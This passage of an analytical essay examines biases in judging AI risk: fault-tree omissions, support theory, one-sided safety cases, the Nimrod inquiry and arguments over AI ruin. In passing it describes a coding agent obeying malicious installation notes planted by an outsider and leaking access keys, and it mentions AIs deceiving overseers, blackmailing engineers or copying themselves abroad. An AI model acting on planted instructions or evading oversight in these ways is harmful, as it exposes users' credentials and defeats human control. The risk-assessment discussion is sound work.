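The three techniques that fit most easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong) have nearly the same weaknesses, so using all three gives much less protection than three independent techniques would. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but they are so expensive that companies may not use them. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. If the two can work together, the main threat to both is that good behaviour in training does not carry over.

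Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of its judgements are debatable. Their table shows neither collusion nor early deception as a threat to iterated amplification, but their discussion of that technique says that systems working on different parts of a task might collude or deceive people. Techniques that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail together. The table would look the same if early deception defeated human feedback in most cases but representation engineering in only a few. It shows where to look for a common cause of failure, but nobody can use it to calculate the probability that several techniques fail together.

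They advise prioritizing techniques that fail under different conditions, sometimes even over more reliable ones. Suppose the first safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, lowers the combined failure rate to 2%. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, lowers it to just 5%.

### How many routes are there?

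Someone who wants to make a system look dangerous can exploit the calculation with ten routes, because the number of routes depends on how finely the analyst divides them. "An outsider plants instructions in a code library" is one route with a 3% chance, but an analyst could divide it by programming language into ten. If the analyst does this properly, the new routes average about 0.3% each, and the total is still about 3%. But 3% sounds suitably small for any single route, and an analyst who assigns it to all ten gets a total of 26%, although nothing about the agent has changed.

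A long list of ways to fail is therefore not evidence by itself that failure is likely. Each way needs a probability, and those probabilities have to shrink as the list is divided more finely. In the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, TFD describes the overestimate that results when they don't, and says that people rarely do the sum explicitly. They are more likely to say that the case for some outcome "is disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit. Researchers dispute whether AI risk is disjunctive, but even if it is, that alone doesn't show how large the risk is.

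TFD's title refers to an error that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. It consists of breaking an outcome into many stages that all have to happen, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them into a very small number. jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's account of three things that go wrong:

1. People fail to condition each stage on the ones before it. If the first four stages have happened, the world is probably different from what the forecaster expected, and the fifth may be much more likely than it seemed at the start.
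2. People overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so they treat some stages as necessary when they are not.
3. People prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing enough stages.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages by what he already believed about Trump, without considering what he would believe if Trump had passed the earlier ones.

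Developers can make a failure story look too unlikely by multiplying separate estimates for each step. Suppose the coding agent's developers estimate a 30% chance that an outsider publishes a library with malicious installation notes, 30% that the agent needs it, 50% that it follows the notes, 50% that nobody notices in time and 50% that the outsider uses the keys. The product is about 1%. But an outsider who goes to this trouble will choose a library that agents often need, and will almost certainly use any keys they receive. Raising the second estimate to 80% and the last to 95% gives nearly 6%. That figure still leaves out the chance that an outsider puts the same instructions in a bug report, which requires no library.

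Dividing a safety story into many steps can make it look less likely than it is, just as it can with a story of disaster. Suppose a critic divides the story into twenty steps and the developers modestly put each at 95%. Multiplying gives a 36% chance that the story holds. To be 90% confident in the whole story, they would need to be about 99.5% confident in each step, and few people would claim that about anything in AI. But a team that understands its model well enough to get the first ten steps right is more likely to get the rest right too. Some steps may also be unnecessary because a safeguard would prevent harm if they failed.

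None of this makes it wrong to multiply probabilities. jefftk was defending his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, which Yudkowsky had called an egregious example of the fallacy. He replied that he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones and could see only one main path to success. He added that companies routinely estimate sales by multiplying the proportion of customers who complete each step, and do so fairly successfully. He conceded that it is hard to imagine unexpected events as vividly as if they had happened, and that his first version had so many "other" categories that failure for "other reasons" came to 75%.

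jefftk's example of a useful check is a person who gives a 50% chance to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. Those figures are consistent only if the person expects any war to be against both at once. An analyst can test a list of routes to failure in the same way, by merging some, splitting others and estimating the probabilities again. If the total changes, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

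## Why do people trust a coherent safety story more than they should?

In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) ran a version of this check using the reasons a car might not start. They gave people different versions of a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, and compared their estimates. People barely noticed when whole branches were missing.

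### The car that would not start

The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how three groups of college students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused. One group saw all seven branches. The other two saw only three of the first six and "all other problems", with a warning that the named problems probably did not cover every possibility.

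Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and mischief together. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems". They put only about twice 7.8% there and divided the rest among the three causes they could see.

Even the doubling is weak evidence that students considered the missing branches. The estimates had to add up to 100, so a student who ignored those branches and scaled up the remaining answers to fill the gap would have raised 7.8% to about 13%.

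In a second study the researchers got the same result, and found that people who saw a pruned tree thought the car less likely to fail at all. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that presenting one branch as two made that kind of problem seem more important, while adding detail made little difference.

*Fault Trees* repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. This gives little reason to hope that expertise solves the problem. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* is a little more encouraging. It found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not fully allow for what was missing.

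Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of causes that nobody has listed for them (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs (ambiguity), and put an ignition fault under "other engine problems" because the ignition branch has been removed. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). To tell these explanations apart, they varied how credible the cover story was and separately observed people coming up with causes.

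Ambiguity does not explain why people with pruned trees thought a failure less likely overall, because moving a cause from one branch to another cannot make the car more reliable. If ambiguity were the whole explanation, the students would have considered every cause and only put some under different branches. A manager who reads a company's list of hazards is in the same position as the people with pruned trees, except that nobody can produce the full tree for comparison.

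### Why unlisted possibilities count for less

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a general account of such judgements in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If s stands for support, the judged probability of A rather than B is:

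P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Under the theory, a description that names the separate ways an event could happen also has at least as much support as one that lumps them together. Listing the ways separately, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid.

For example, suppose a reviewer of the coding agent gives "serious harm this year" a support of 1 and "no serious harm this year" a support of 19. The judged risk is 1/20, or 5%. A colleague then unpacks "serious harm" into leaked keys, deleted data, a sabotaged update and anything else, and the reviewer gives these supports of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, which total 2.5. The judged risk rises to 2.5/21.5, or about 12%, although the reviewer has learned nothing new about the agent.

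An unlisted hazard can affect the estimate only through "anything else", and people give that phrase much less weight than they would give the hazards it covers if each were named. The students who were shown the car's fault tree underweighted "all other problems" in the same way. According to *Support Theory*, the effect is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. Asking "in how many of 1,000 companies would this agent cause serious harm?" may therefore help a little, but the students were already estimating frequencies and still showed the effect.

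Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, describe how the same effect applies to the hypothesis itself, which usually seems less likely when its alternatives are unpacked. A critic can therefore lower a manager's confidence that nothing will go wrong just by naming things that could. The theory does not establish whether 5% or 12% is nearer the truth, and a critic who keeps naming possible failures could push the estimate far too high.

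Fault trees and support theory are about lists of alternatives. The steps of a safety story all have to hold, so they are not alternatives, and neither idea explains how people judge them.

### Seven red marbles

Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, offered people a choice of bets. In one, they would win if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. In another, they would win if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, slightly lower than the first bet's 50%.

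People also preferred the even bet to one that paid if they drew at least one red marble in seven attempts from a bag that was 10% red. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, so they had ranked the three bets from least likely to win to most likely.

Tversky and his colleague Daniel Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, in which people start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and do not adjust it enough for the seven draws. A safety story is like the seven reds in a row, and the risk of failure is like the single red that turns up somewhere in seven attempts. Someone who anchors in this way will overrate the story and underrate the risk, even with a complete list of hazards and correct figures for each one. However, the bets' chances of winning differ by only a few percentage points, so the choices are better evidence of the error's direction than of its size. The draws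 also did not form a story, so nothing in the experiment depended on whether the steps made sense together.

### Hearing one side

A safety case, like a lawyer's argument, presents one side, and its readers usually know this. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested whether people who know they are hearing one side make enough allowance for it. In one of its six legal cases, a union representative refused to stop talking to employees on the floor of a drugstore. The manager called the police, who arrested the representative, and he sued the store.

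Some students read the background and one side's arguments. Others, the jurors, read both sides and voted. All of them estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90% confident contained the true number.

The researchers made it as easy as they could for students who read only one side to allow for the other. The missing arguments contained no new facts and were fairly predictable from the background, and for every case the students were reminded that the jurors had seen more. Even so, students predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading only the defendant's, while the jurors predicted 11.3.

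The one-sided readers were also slightly more confident than the jurors. Their ranges were 10.4 votes wide on average, while the jurors' were 11.1. Their predictions were less accurate than the jurors' when they had read the plaintiff's side, and about equally accurate when they had read the defendant's. The difference in confidence is small, but the one-sided readers should have been less confident than the jurors because they had not heard half the arguments.

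Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on how coherent the available information is. One side's arguments form a coherent account, and adding the other side's arguments makes it less coherent. Of these experiments, theirs bears most directly on why a coherent safety story is persuasive. The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, so readers may misjudge a safety case most when both the case and the objections to it are good.

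In another experiment, 203 students watched actors argue one side of the case or both, in speeches of nearly four minutes. The gap was wider this time, with students predicting 12.6 votes for the plaintiff after hearing only the plaintiff's side and 7.7 after hearing only the other.

The last experiment tested a simple remedy by asking half the students, before they made a prediction, to rate whether the arguments they had not seen would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had seen. This reduced the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average they expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker, which suggests that the other students had hardly thought about the missing side, rather than dismissed it. Before approving the coding agent, a reviewer could similarly ask how strong the case against release would be if someone had put as much work into it as into the case for release.

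### Worst cases that change nothing

The students in those experiments had no interest in who won. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) studied students who did care about the outcome, in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times*. Each student chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a story about how they would complete it. Some wrote a best case, some a worst case and some a realistic account. They then predicted when they would actually finish.

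The realistic stories were much more like the best cases than the worst ones. They mentioned about half a problem each on average, compared with almost six in the worst cases. Yet the students who had just written about those problems were no more cautious in their predictions than the others. Across the three groups, students expected on average to finish 1.35 days before the deadline but finished almost exactly on it, and 20% were late even though none had expected to be.

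Newby-Clark and colleagues then tried to get students to give pessimistic stories more weight in their predictions. They asked for three different stories instead of an extreme worst case, but only the first and most hopeful one was clearly related to the final prediction. Asking for the worst case before the best did not help either.

The students may have had a good reason to ignore their pessimistic stories, since they had generally rated them as implausible. To test this, the researchers asked 98 students to write about completing their income tax returns. Some wrote pessimistic stories using events they considered highly likely, and others used events they considered highly unlikely. The two groups expected to finish about 14 and 16 days before the deadline, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But plausible optimistic stories did make people expect to finish earlier than implausible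 ones did.

Another 98 students each read one of these tax stories and predicted when its writer would finish. Readers of optimistic stories predicted about 22 days before the deadline, and readers of pessimistic ones about 6. In the cases the researchers could check, the writers of the pessimistic stories had finished about 13 days before it. These outsiders took the pessimistic stories too seriously, so vivid stories of failure can mislead people too.

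Newby-Clark and colleagues concluded that the writers ignored pessimistic stories because they wanted to finish early and believed they could overcome any obstacle. The researchers acknowledge that the outsiders also knew less about the task and had read a story instead of writing one. They studied only individuals with deadlines, and note that groups might behave differently.

A developer with a launch date has the same personal interest and sense of control as the students. If its staff react as the students did, they could write an honest, detailed section on how their agent might fail and still release the agent on the planned date. The section might still be useful to a reader outside the company. One question removed more than half of the bias in Brenner's readers, who had no stake, while the students with assignments wrote whole stories of failure and did not change their minds. The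 tasks were so different that this comparison is only suggestive.

### The Nimrod safety case

Nearly all of these experiments used students, but professional engineers can be overconfident too. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If each range had really had a 50% chance, and the engineers' errors had been independent, all seven would have missed less than 1% of the time. But the engineers were all assessing the same embankment, so they may have shared a mistake.

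In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. In *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of an independent inquiry into the loss, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

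According to Haddon-Cave, the people who produced the case assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for about thirty years. They saw their job as documenting this, and the work became a paperwork exercise. They left many hazards open or unclassified, and did not recognise how dangerous it was to have a very hot air duct where leaking fuel could reach it. QinetiQ, the company meant to give independent advice, did not challenge the work properly.

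Slovic and colleagues describe the same reasoning in bad drivers, who speed and tailgate on trip after trip without an accident and take this as proof of their skill. Thirty years of flying was evidence about the Nimrod's safety, but it was weaker than it looked because the aircraft had changed over that time. For instance, the RAF had added in-flight refuelling, so the earlier flights provided little evidence about the dangers of refuelling.

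Haddon-Cave's account is good evidence that an assumption of safety can ruin a safety case. But it covers only one case, which he examined because the aircraft had crashed, and the flaws were easier to see after the crash. It doesn't show how common the same fault is in other safety cases.

### Setting out to show that a system is unsafe

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. The engineers will look for signs of safety, and they can find some in almost any system.

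Leveson adds that designers already have reasons to believe their design is safe, so a safety engineer who writes those reasons down contributes little. Safety engineers have been useful because they assume that the system can cause harm and look for how it could. She therefore wants them to try to show that the system is unsafe.

The evidence that changing the instructions helps is mixed. Newby-Clark and colleagues summarise two experiments by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in 1980. People who wrote down reasons for and against their belief were less overconfident than people who wrote down none in the first experiment, but not in the second. However, the 1980 study and later ones found that reasons against a belief affect people's confidence more than reasons for it, which supports Leveson's choice of task.

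New instructions would not change a developer's incentives. A developer that writes its own safety case chooses the tests, selects the reviewers and decides when there is enough evidence. Its revenue from a release is nearly certain and comes soon, while any harm is uncertain, may come later and may fall mostly on other people.

Retesting only after failures can distort a safety case without anyone lying. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous coding agent 20% of the time. Whenever the agent fails, the developers suspect a fault in the test, adjust it and run it again, stopping at the first pass. If they allow up to three attempts and the results are independent, a dangerous agent will pass with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The developers may sincerely believe each adjustment improved the test, but a reviewer who sees only the final result will think the chance of a false pass was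 20%.

If someone other than the developer writes the safety case, they may not know where to look, because the developer's staff know the system best. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and produced in-house, with less paper and less reliance on contractors, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". The people who operate an air force's aircraft are the ones who die if it catches fire, so they have a strong reason to look for hazards. An AI company's staff also know their product well, but they may not be the ones it harms.

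### What a written case exposes

Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers who don't write them are just as biased, and that their assumptions are harder to find. If the coding agent's developers only feel that it is safe, a critic has nothing specific to challenge, whereas anyone can look for a counterexample to a written completeness claim.

The Nimrod safety case partly supports this reply. Haddon-Cave could find its faults because there was a document to examine, but by then the aircraft had crashed. For the reply to hold, a competent critic with enough authority to delay the release must read the case beforehand, as QinetiQ had the chance to do for the Nimrod.

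Authors can also criticize their own argument, as Buhl and colleagues did with their debate-based safety case. But that case was hypothetical, and they had no product waiting for approval. A developer's staff would have to be equally frank about an argument that a launch depended on, and the experiments with assignments and tax returns suggest that many people find this hard.

Neither side has the measurements to settle the dispute. Leveson complained in 2011 that there were opinions about safety cases and advice on how to write them, but hardly any evidence on whether they work. None of the experiments on fault trees, one-sided arguments or deadlines used a real safety case, so their figures can't be applied to one. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much bias real cases contain or how much of it a good reviewer removes.

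An experiment could test Leveson's proposal directly. Researchers could plant known flaws in a safety case and give it to three groups of engineers. The first would review it, the second would rate how strong the opposing case might be before reviewing it, and the third would have to argue that the system is unsafe. The researchers would then count the planted flaws each group found and the sound steps each wrongly rejected. Outside reviewers have already begun to examine AI developers' published safety arguments, but without such a comparison it is hard to tell how many of the flaws they find come from bias and how many from the difficulty of the subject.

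## Can failure stories mislead just as badly?

Critics can fill a failure story with unchecked details as easily as developers can fill a safety story. People who read pessimistic tax stories expected the writers to finish about a week later than the writers actually did. A reviewer who learns to distrust safety stories and trust failure stories may therefore only swap one bias for another. Some arguments that AI will end in catastrophe also need completeness claims.

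### Details that make a disaster seem likelier

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of that suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together.

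Those averages are inconsistent, because any year with both events is also a year with a suspension. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. A study of 245 students had the same result, with a probability of 2.2% given to a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

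Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people more naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. For example, if Russia did invade Poland, a break in relations would be fairly likely. People then anchor on that high figure and overestimate the chance that both happen. Many failure stories about AI have this form. If an outsider has already planted instructions and the agent has already read them, it is easy to believe that the keys will leak.

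A motive can have the same effect. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. That rose to 50% when the finding added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive tends to have this effect when it is plausible, fairly likely in itself and not the first thing people would think of. An AI system's hidden goal could easily be such a motive.

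Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that most such "errors", including this one, do not violate probability theory. He said researchers had ignored distinctions that matter to the theory, such as the one between the probability of a single event (like a diplomatic crisis in 1983) and how often something happens in a group.

Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% wrongly gave the second question the higher answer. When the researchers asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% did. When students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 11%.

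But people made the same mistake when nobody mentioned probability. Students chose a sequence of colours, and then a die with four green faces and two red ones was rolled 20 times. They won $25 if their sequence came up. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never win unless the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

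The forecasters also did not misread the short question as "a suspension without an invasion". The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so the people asked only about the suspension saw no mention of an invasion and had no reason to rule one out.

It is harder to say which group was wrong. A forecaster who had never thought of an invasion of Poland could learn from the longer question, and might reasonably give it a higher figure than a colleague gave the shorter one. In that case the lower estimate was wrong, and the story usefully reminded people of a route they had missed. Tversky and Kahneman say that people may overestimate events that make a good story, underestimate those that do not, or both. So the experiment shows that detail raises estimates, but not that it makes them too high.

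They also warn that judging probability by scenarios leads to the error in Bar-Hillel's bets, which makes a plan with many steps look too likely to succeed. Details make both safety and failure stories seem more likely, but this second bias helps only the safety story. But the researchers designed their questions to produce errors, so the results do not show how often either bias affects a real assessment.

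### What a longer list does to the estimate

A critic can also tell many short failure stories instead of one long one. Under support theory, naming the separate ways an event could happen should raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) cites studies that found increases for product failures, trial verdicts and financial audit outcomes. In one study it cites, listing the ways a patient might survive made survival seem more likely, so a developer could do the same by listing safeguards.

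But lists do not always have this effect. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical cases did not change people's estimates and listing unusual ones lowered them. For example, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

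Sloman and colleagues suggest that this happens because people judge a category by the examples they have in mind. When asked about disease, they think of common fatal diseases. If the question names less typical ones, they may think of those instead. The estimate falls if the named diseases seem less likely than the ones they replace, and rises if they seem more likely.

*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports an earlier experiment on the size of this effect. Students read about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and estimated how likely it was that she hated some types of pet. Others were asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Over a set of such questions, estimates averaged 56% with no example, 57% with a typical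 one such as tarantulas and 45% with an unusual one such as horses. Students who had only studied a list of words that included the unusual example averaged 55%, so the example lowered the estimate only when it was part of the question.

Suppose a critic warns that the coding agent could cause serious harm "by blackmailing an engineer, copying itself abroad or in some other way". A manager who finds both examples far-fetched may think less about leaked keys and deleted data, and end up less worried than before. A varied list might do better. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai compared lists of similar examples with lists of diverse ones in four experiments with 1,115 people. The diverse lists led to higher probability estimates overall.

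Giving each item its own probability can also lower the estimate. Karmarkar and Kupor told people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. They told some that this risk came from seven kinds of flea, with a separate probability for each, such as 8% or 10%. In experiments like this one, people judged the outcome less likely when they saw the separate probabilities, even if they had also seen the total.

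This effect seems to come mostly from a few confused readers. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers. Most people who saw the separate figures still answered close to 58%, while a few gave much lower figures, some because they had averaged the probabilities instead of adding them. People who mentioned the 58% in their explanations showed no effect. A company that lists seven routes to harm at about 1% each should therefore also state the total, or some readers may think the whole risk is about 1%.

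### Does ruin or survival need everything to go right?

Even people who judged every probability perfectly could disagree about which outcome needs several things to happen together. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (posted as So8res, 2022) in reply to people who thought he was predicting an unlikely chain of disasters. He believes that "most of the outcome space is full of AGI ruin", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI "in our lifetimes" above 90%.

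His reason is a long list of things that have to go right, which he divides into three groups:

- **The world:** there must be some way to use early AGI to stop anyone from destroying the world. A leading organisation must know of it and have enough time to build and align its system. Governments must not get in the way.
- **The research:** people working on alignment must see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it. They must do much of this work before they have an AGI to study.
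- **The developers:** their organisation must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs and avoid leaking the technology.

If one missing condition is enough for ruin, then ruin is disjunctive.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival instead. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

1. **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
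2. **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
4. **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy humanity.

Any one of these is enough, so survival is disjunctive, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chance that each one fails given that the earlier ones have failed. They give several sets of figures as illustrations:

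| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The middle columns give the chance that each survival story comes true if the earlier ones have failed. The strong optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at 34%, so the optimist thinks survival is about three times as likely. Cappelen and colleagues say 6,561 times as likely, but that figure is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's.

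Cappelen and colleagues argue that each survival story faces serious difficulties and that the chance of humanity's destruction is therefore significant, say at least 5%. They want people who dismiss AI risk to explain how humanity will survive, instead of only finding fault with stories of its destruction.

But the multiplication is correct only if there is no fifth way to survive. Suppose there is one, with a 30% chance of working if the other four fail. The pessimist's estimate then falls from 66% to 46%, and the moderate optimist's from about 6% to about 4%. Leaving out a survival story makes the estimated risk too high, just as leaving out a hazard makes it too low. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, but they see no reason why adding to it would support the strong optimist.

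The best argument against always giving failure stories more weight is that their weight depends on the claim being made. One good counterexample disproves the claim that an AI system cannot cause serious harm. But someone who claims that AI will probably destroy humanity has to account for every way things could turn out well. A single survival story with a 40% chance of coming true limits the risk of destruction to at most 60%.

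### The same events in both forms

The two arguments emphasise different parts of the same structure. In a simplified version:

Destruction = powerful AI is built AND (alignment research fails OR developers do not use its results) AND nobody stops the AI

Survival = powerful AI is never built OR (alignment research succeeds AND developers use its results) OR somebody stops the AI

The two lines describe the same events, and each is the negation of the other. Soares concentrates on the brackets, where every condition has to hold for alignment to work, while Cappelen and colleagues focus on the parts outside the brackets, where any one success is enough.

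The structure alone does not make either outcome likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds powerful AI. If they do, alignment research has a 70% chance of succeeding, and developers have a 70% chance of using the results if it does. Alignment then has a 49% chance of working and a 51% chance of failing. If it fails, there is a 50% chance that nobody stops the AI. The chance of destruction is 0.8 × 0.51 × 0.5, or about 20%. Changing the four figures to 95%, 30%, 30% and 95% gives about 82%, while 50%, 90%, 90% and 20% gives about 2%.

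Soares knows that his conditions are related, and had warned others against carelessly multiplying the probabilities of a forecast's stages. He says a world able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the rest, so survival is more likely than the product of the separate probabilities. He also accepts that success in one area can make up for failure in another. For example, a very good technical solution might make coordination between organisations unnecessary.

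These concessions make the length of his list much less important. Suppose survival needs twelve independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding. The chance that all twelve hold is 28%, and twelve more conditions of the same kind would lower it to 8%. Suppose instead that humanity has a 20% chance of handling AI competently, that each condition has a 99% chance of holding if it does, and that survival is impossible if it doesn't. Twelve conditions then give an 18% chance of survival, and twenty-four give 16%. Doubling the list makes little difference because survival depends mostly on whether humanity handles AI competently.

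Soares likewise writes that his argument could fail only if humanity quickly becomes far more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. His main evidence that this won't happen is the American government's response to COVID-19 and his view that most alignment research does not address the lethal problems. Someone who thinks governments and companies respond better to some dangers than to others could accept his whole list and still reject his 90% estimate.

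### What the pessimists leave out

In the comments on Soares's post, a reader called titotal objected that Soares had assumed, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity. In the simplified version above, this means treating "nobody stops the AI" as certain. If the chance of that is really 50%, the risk is half as large. Titotal added that an AI system could do things people do not want without driving humanity extinct.

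Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied with reasons for the missing premise. He argued that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible, and that AlphaGo Zero, an AI system that taught itself to play Go, took about 72 hours to overtake 2,500 years of human thought about the game. He admitted that this did not prove the same would happen in science or engineering. Go also has fixed rules and a simulator that never breaks, while an AI fighting humanity would need to obtain resources such as electricity and hardware.

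Another reader, RAB, complained that the post seemed to teach people Soares's view instead of defending it against informed critics. RAB wanted more on whether AGI might be further away than Soares thought, whether it might develop slowly, and whether early accidents might prompt a huge effort to avert disaster. Bensinger answered that the post was for people who did not understand why Soares called the risk disjunctive.

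That is a fair defence of an explanation, and Soares does call his list a toy model. He also discusses early accidents, though he considers it wishful thinking to hope they will alert people to the danger. But he does not give a probability for any condition on the list, so the post explains why he is pessimistic without showing whether 90% is roughly right.

An estimate of the risk of disaster can also be too low. Cappelen and colleagues cite Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) as a different approach, in which a series of premises together imply that AI is an existential risk. Multiplying the probabilities of premises like these gives the chance that they all hold, which is the risk from one kind of disaster. An estimate for power-seeking AI would leave out an attack on humanity by terrorists using an obedient AI system, because the system would not have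 to seek power for itself.

Suppose an argument of this kind has five premises, each with a 60% chance given the ones before it. The chance that all five hold is about 8%. If there is also a 3% chance of catastrophe from terrorist misuse, the total risk is between 8% and 11%. So anyone who quotes 8% as the whole risk from AI is making a completeness claim, even though the argument is about failure. Soares also leaves out misuse, but he says openly that his figure covers only misalignment.

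### When a wrong story is still useful

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were a poor way to measure probability but could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible. A failure story can do both even if its details are wrong.

Suppose the coding agent's developers respond to the story about the installation notes by pointing out, correctly, that their agent can install libraries only from an internal server where outsiders cannot publish. The story as told could not happen. But while checking it, an engineer discovers that the agent can send any file to any address without anyone noticing. The critic was wrong about the library but still led the company to a missing safeguard. Blocking unapproved connections would protect the company from instructions planted in a bug report, or from an agent that sent the keys to the wrong address by mistake.

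The developers can make a repair like this without an exact probability, because an afternoon's work is worthwhile whether the risk is 0.1% or 3%. They need one if the critic wants them to cancel the release. They could start by asking how many of 100 companies using the agent for a year would lose customer records by any route, then how many would encounter planted instructions, and finally how many would lose records because of those instructions. The third answer should not be higher than either of the others, and if it is, the story has probably affected somebody's judgement.

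Without estimates like these, the developers may deal with the most frightening stories first. They could spend months making sure the agent cannot copy itself to a foreign data centre and never cancel the access keys of people who have left the company.

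## How often has hazard identification missed what mattered?

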